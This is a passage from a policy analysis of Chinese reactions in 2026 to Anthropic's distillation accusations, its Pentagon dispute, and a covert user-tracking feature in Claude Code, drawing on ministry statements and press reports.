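Anthropic's writing supports this. Amodei's *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI* opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. The danger in that scene is to a whole civilisation. In the disclosure, Anthropic also worried about non-state actors building biological weapons, and about copied abilities spreading "beyond any single government's control" if Chinese companies released their models openly.

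But that last phrase is a problem for the column, because someone who feared powerful AI equally in every government's hands would hardly be reassured by a government controlling it.

Amodei's statement of 26 February is even harder to reconcile with the column, because it suggests he wants democracies to have more powerful AI than their autocratic adversaries. He began by saying it was important to use AI to defend democracies and "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". He boasted that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks, where Claude helped with operational planning and cyber operations. He supported export controls because they would preserve a "democratic advantage".

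Anthropic's actual restrictions are lopsided in the same way. It refused to sell Claude to any company under majority Chinese ownership, even for harmless work such as translating menus, but let the US military use Claude for nearly everything. Its ban on mass surveillance covered only people in the United States, so it did not protect people in China, and Amodei explicitly supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

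The column is more accurate on autonomous weapons. Amodei wanted reliable models and proper oversight before such weapons were deployed, much as Xinzhi Observatory described. But he also offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, which he would be unlikely to do if he thought nobody should have them.

Both disputes fit better with a different principle, that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies in AI but should not use it in ways that undermine democracy at home. The first part explains Anthropic's support for export controls, its ban on Chinese-owned customers and its anger over distillation. The second explains why Amodei would help to spy on foreign governments but refuse to help with mass surveillance of Americans. Explaining his objection to autonomous weapons also requires a more ordinary principle, that a supplier should not sell a product for a job the product cannot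 yet do safely.

Xinzhi Observatory was right that Anthropic did not contradict itself that week, but it probably misidentified the principle behind the company's actions. The difference matters to Chinese readers because, if Anthropic feared powerful AI in anyone's hands, a Chinese lab with strict safeguards could hope to satisfy it. Amodei's words suggest that he would still see such a lab as a problem as long as it answered to the Chinese Communist Party.

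Alternatively, Anthropic's principles may be mostly a cover for business. In November a commentator writing as Yuanbianliang argued that Amodei's moral positions kept coinciding with his company's commercial interests, in *Anthropic最大的风险，是阿莫代伊“德不配位”* (2026) ("Anthropic's biggest risk is that Amodei's virtue does not match his position"). The article also accused him of reversing himself on chip sales to China within four months. The suspicion is reasonable, because chip controls and action against distillation would both hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

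The Pentagon dispute is the hardest case for this view to explain. Jingxiang Studio's profile put the cost of refusing at a $200 million contract. That understates the cost, because the blacklisting also threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors and civilian agencies. Anthropic may have gained customers from the publicity, but it could not have counted on that when Amodei refused.

### What commentators concluded about American AI governance

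In response to the blacklisting, a TMTPost writer argued that Washington and Silicon Valley had moved from a hidden struggle to open confrontation. The writer thought that "idealists like Anthropic" could not balance commerce and ethics for long, and that artificial general intelligence had never had a neutral zone.

The forecast of a general break between the government and the AI industry has not held up well. The government fell out badly with Anthropic over the company's terms, but most of the industry kept working with the government. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the night Anthropic was blacklisted. The White House was talking to Anthropic again by April, and Trump had dinner with Amodei in September.

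ChinaTalk reports that many observers believed China had already settled what Americans were fighting about. Chinese AI companies never pretended that they could set their own limits on military use. This may spare Beijing a public dispute, but it settles only who sets those limits. In February 2025 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an essay in which the scholar Zhu Qichao asked who is responsible when an AI weapon makes a mistake. He also described how humans were moving from operating weapons systems from within to supervising them from outside. ChinaTalk takes the publication of such essays as a sign that Chinese leaders still consider the matter open.

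Other Chinese observers were disappointed in the United States. Some had believed a company there could refuse the state on safety grounds, and the blacklisting weakened that belief. Weijin Research, citing the American commentator Dean Ball, warned about its effect on entrepreneurs and on where talented people choose to work.

The scholars in Yang's article wanted international rules. Jiang called for agreed limits on military AI within the United Nations. Sun thought a total ban was too abstract and proposed graded safeguards that countries could verify, starting with meaningful human control over the most dangerous weapons. He said verification would be difficult because inspectors cannot count AI systems as they count missiles, and companies and armed forces keep the details secret. His proposal is close enough to Amodei's demand for human oversight that the two might agree on much of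 a treaty, although Amodei would still want the democracies to have the better models.

In March, commentators had complained that the American government was crushing a company for having scruples. By the end of August, Yuyuan Tantian was complaining that it kept giving way to companies. Its example was an executive order on testing advanced models before release, which officials had weakened by cutting the period of government access from 90 days to 30 and stressing that participation was voluntary.

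A government can bully its military suppliers and still be lax about products sold to the public, so both descriptions can be true. Yuyuan Tantian blamed the laxity on Washington's wish to keep its technological lead. Amodei had cited the same lead as a reason for cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

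## How did the Chinese government and the accused companies respond?

The Chinese government said almost nothing about Anthropic's accusation in February. It defended the accused companies at length only after the White House adopted the accusation, and it directed its arguments at Washington rather than Anthropic. Of the three companies, only Moonshot is known to have denied copying Claude, and its denial, in July, concerned a newer model. Programmers in China continued to use Claude.

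### February and March

Anthropic published its disclosure at about 2 a.m. Beijing time on 24 February, at the end of the Chinese New Year holiday. Later that day, the news agency AFP asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, to comment. She replied, "I'm not familiar with that," according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026*.

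Mao had just given Reuters nearly the same answer about the claim that DeepSeek had trained a model on banned Nvidia chips, but in that answer she added that China had often made its position on American chip exports clear. She cited no such position on distillation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript for the next day contains no questions about Anthropic.

Officials were more willing to criticise the Pentagon. On 3 March a television reporter asked Mao about reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading companies about using AI tools to find weaknesses in China's power grids. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), she complained that the US government "even asks major tech companies" to serve its political and military aims. She did not mention that Anthropic had just refused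 part of such a request.

On 11 March, a reporter asked China's Ministry of National Defence about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI. According to the ministry's bilingual statement, its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and said the world of the film *The Terminator* "could one day come true". Jiang did not name Anthropic, but AFP's report, published by Dawn as *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*, covered his remarks alongside the company's blacklisting.

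The ministry's Chinese and English texts both say that humans must stay in charge of military AI, but only the English adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. That requirement is close to Amodei's condition for autonomous weapons. Neither ministry addressed his other exception, mass domestic surveillance, where a comparison with China's own practices would have been awkward.

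### What the companies said

Two days after the disclosure, Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally responded, according to Deep News. DeepSeek and MiniMax do not appear to have answered publicly since. After the American security agencies published their advisory in September, The Next Web noted that none of the six companies was known to have rebutted the details, including a claim that teams had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them.

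Moonshot replied in July, after Kratsios accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. It attributed K3's gains to its own architectural work, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of 'AI hegemonism' and threatens countermeasures*. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a company can improve a model's architecture, which determines how it computes, and also train it on distilled answers. Moonshot's reply also did not address the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic had counted in February.

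The other two companies' silence is poor evidence of guilt. Anthropic had published few details that a company could disprove, and admitting to using Claude would have meant admitting to breaking Anthropic's terms. Even an innocent company might have stayed silent to avoid attention while American officials were discussing sanctions.

### The case that distillation is normal

The government's position was still general in mid-July, when Shanghai hosted the World AI Conference. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reported that Xi Jinping criticised American limits on sharing technology in his speech, and that Beijing rejected the distillation claims. The next day, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin spoke about openness and invited other countries to join a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of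 his remarks, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), does not mention distillation.

Kratsios made his accusation four days later, and China's embassy in Washington responded within days. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 (2026) reported that the embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, called the charge entirely unfounded and said that China respected intellectual property.

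The Chinese Ministry of Commerce followed on 27 July, after Bessent had threatened sanctions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that they were a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models.

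CSET observed in its introduction that the ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. These positions are in tension, though I think CSET slightly overstates the denial. The ministry said that Washington had no evidence and was wrong to accuse the companies of *relying* on distillation, but it did not say outright that Moonshot had never used it. The ministry could consistently make both arguments, but presenting distillation as ordinary made it harder to believe that Chinese companies had abstained.

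The ministry's best factual point was that Chinese models had come out very soon after the American models they allegedly copied. This point has some force for Fable, which had been on sale only briefly before K3 appeared. It is much weaker for older versions of Claude, which a Chinese company could have been querying for months.

The claim that Americans distil Chinese models also has good support. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. This is a better example than Cursor's because Thinking Machines trained on the Chinese model's output. Neither company needed false accounts, however, and the commerce ministry defended distillation without discussing how the accused companies had got access to Claude.

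Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance had made the fullest version of the argument in May. It argued that American companies had spent billions of dollars on training and wanted the government to protect them from rivals who could obtain similar abilities cheaply. It also said that distillation cannot transfer a model's underlying design, and cited DeepSeek's methods for making models cheaper to run as examples of Chinese innovation.

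However, the centre also made a forecast that undercut its own position. It expected American measures against distillation to raise costs late in training and cause a shortage of high-quality synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI models. The measures could hardly cause such a shortage unless developers were getting much of that material from American models.

ByteDance's ban on distillation also counts against the claim that everyone distils. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, imposed the ban in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower. If the report is right, at least one large Chinese developer thought distilling competitors' models was useful but avoidable.

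Chinese officials conceded slightly more in private than in public. American and Chinese regulators discussed the matter in Chengdu in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitments, and the only account of what they said comes from the American side.

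### The September reply and Anthropic's terms

The joint American advisory of 8 September drew two replies the next day. Mao, who had said in February that she was unaware of the matter, credited China's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*.

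The Chinese Ministry of Commerce (2026) gave a longer answer and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. Most of it repeated the July argument, but the ministry added an accusation that certain American AI companies were abusing their strong market position by putting unfair terms in their user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions. It suspected that the distillation charge was meant to give those terms official backing.

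This was the closest any official came to addressing Anthropic's complaint about broken terms. A supplier is normally free to decide where it sells. If the terms were unfair, breaking them would be less serious, but that would not justify thousands of accounts under false identities.

The state news agency Xinhua left the passage out of its English summary, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It may have been saving space. People who read only the English version saw a complaint about Washington, but not the full text's other complaint, which fits Anthropic well. That complaint could also fit other American developers that keep their models out of China.

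### Was Beijing aiming at Anthropic?

None of these ministry statements names Anthropic, probably in part because ministries normally respond to other governments. In February there was only a company's blog post to answer, but by July there was a threat of sanctions. The state press also focused on U.S. officials. In August, Science and Technology Daily's staff article *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026) began with Kratsios and Bessent.

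The omission was also convenient in March because it let Jiang use Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon without taking a view of the company. The dispute supported the defence ministry's argument that the United States was reckless with military AI, but praising Anthropic would have been awkward given the company's record on China.

Chinese officials' view of Anthropic has to be inferred, and the clearest hint is in the commerce ministry's September reply, which said Washington was tying the interests of "certain companies and capital" to national security. This suggests that the ministry sees companies like Anthropic as businesses that have persuaded the US government to protect their markets. The Pentagon, by contrast, had spent most of the year treating Anthropic as a supplier that would not do what the government wanted. A commerce ministry naturally focuses on commercial motives, so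 the rest of the Chinese government may not share its view. But nothing in the statements suggests that Chinese officials thought better of Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

### Claude inside China

Claude Code became popular with Chinese programmers despite Anthropic's restrictions, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*. AI expert Guo Tao told Chen (2026), in *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code*, that Alibaba had encouraged its staff to use both foreign and domestic AI tools and that its programmers often used Claude Code.

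In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation, citing 28.8 million exchanges across almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer could easily send that many during ordinary work, so the volume alone does not show distillation. Anthropic presumably looked at what the accounts asked for, but it has not published the prompts.

Anthropic was also looking for Chinese users in a new way. In late June, many of them reported that it had suspended their accounts without warning. Developers then said that Claude Code was checking a computer's time zone and proxy settings and inserting subtle markers into the prompts it sent to Anthropic. A reseller can hide a customer's account and internet address, but Claude Code runs on the customer's own machine and can add a marker that passes through the reseller unnoticed.

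An Anthropic employee confirmed on X that the feature was "an experiment we launched in March" against unauthorised resellers and distillation, so Anthropic started it within about five weeks of the disclosure.

On 8 July a cybersecurity platform run by China's industry ministry warned that the feature was a "backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without their consent, as Reuters' *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* reported. The platform told users of the affected versions to uninstall them or upgrade to a release without the code. Anthropic does not sell the product in China. It responded that Chinese users should not have had access to Claude at all, according to Asokan (2026), in *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code*.

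"Backdoor" is a strong word. It usually means a hidden way into a system, and the employee acknowledged something closer to a hidden tracker. But the complaint had substance because customers had to discover the feature themselves. It also slightly supported the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might change its software without saying so, although this was a commercial tool and the hidden code was meant to identify customers, not to make Claude fail.

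Alibaba classed Claude Code as high-risk software and banned it at work from 10 July, according to Chen's source. Guo said the company feared its research data could leak or be traced. Its staff may have been distilling Claude or merely using it against Anthropic's rules, but either way Alibaba would have had reason to worry about tracing. It also had a commercial reason for the ban, because it told employees to switch to its own coding tool, Qoder.

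### Distillation in November

For its November report, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, with software to automate the process and specialist staff to prepare the material. The government was encouraging the technique to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though its documents contained no instruction to distil American models.

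In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI's models to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they then refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on another model's answers is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

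These papers are stronger evidence than a developer's traffic records in one respect, because the researchers themselves describe training on American models' answers. That makes a blanket denial by Beijing very hard to defend. But the examples Reuters describes in detail all involve OpenAI's models, not Claude, and the latest dates from February 2026, so they provide little evidence of whether Chinese developers changed their behaviour after Anthropic's accusation. The main public evidence on that question is still Anthropic's count of the Alibaba traffic in April, May and June.

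Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The day before the report came out, Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.
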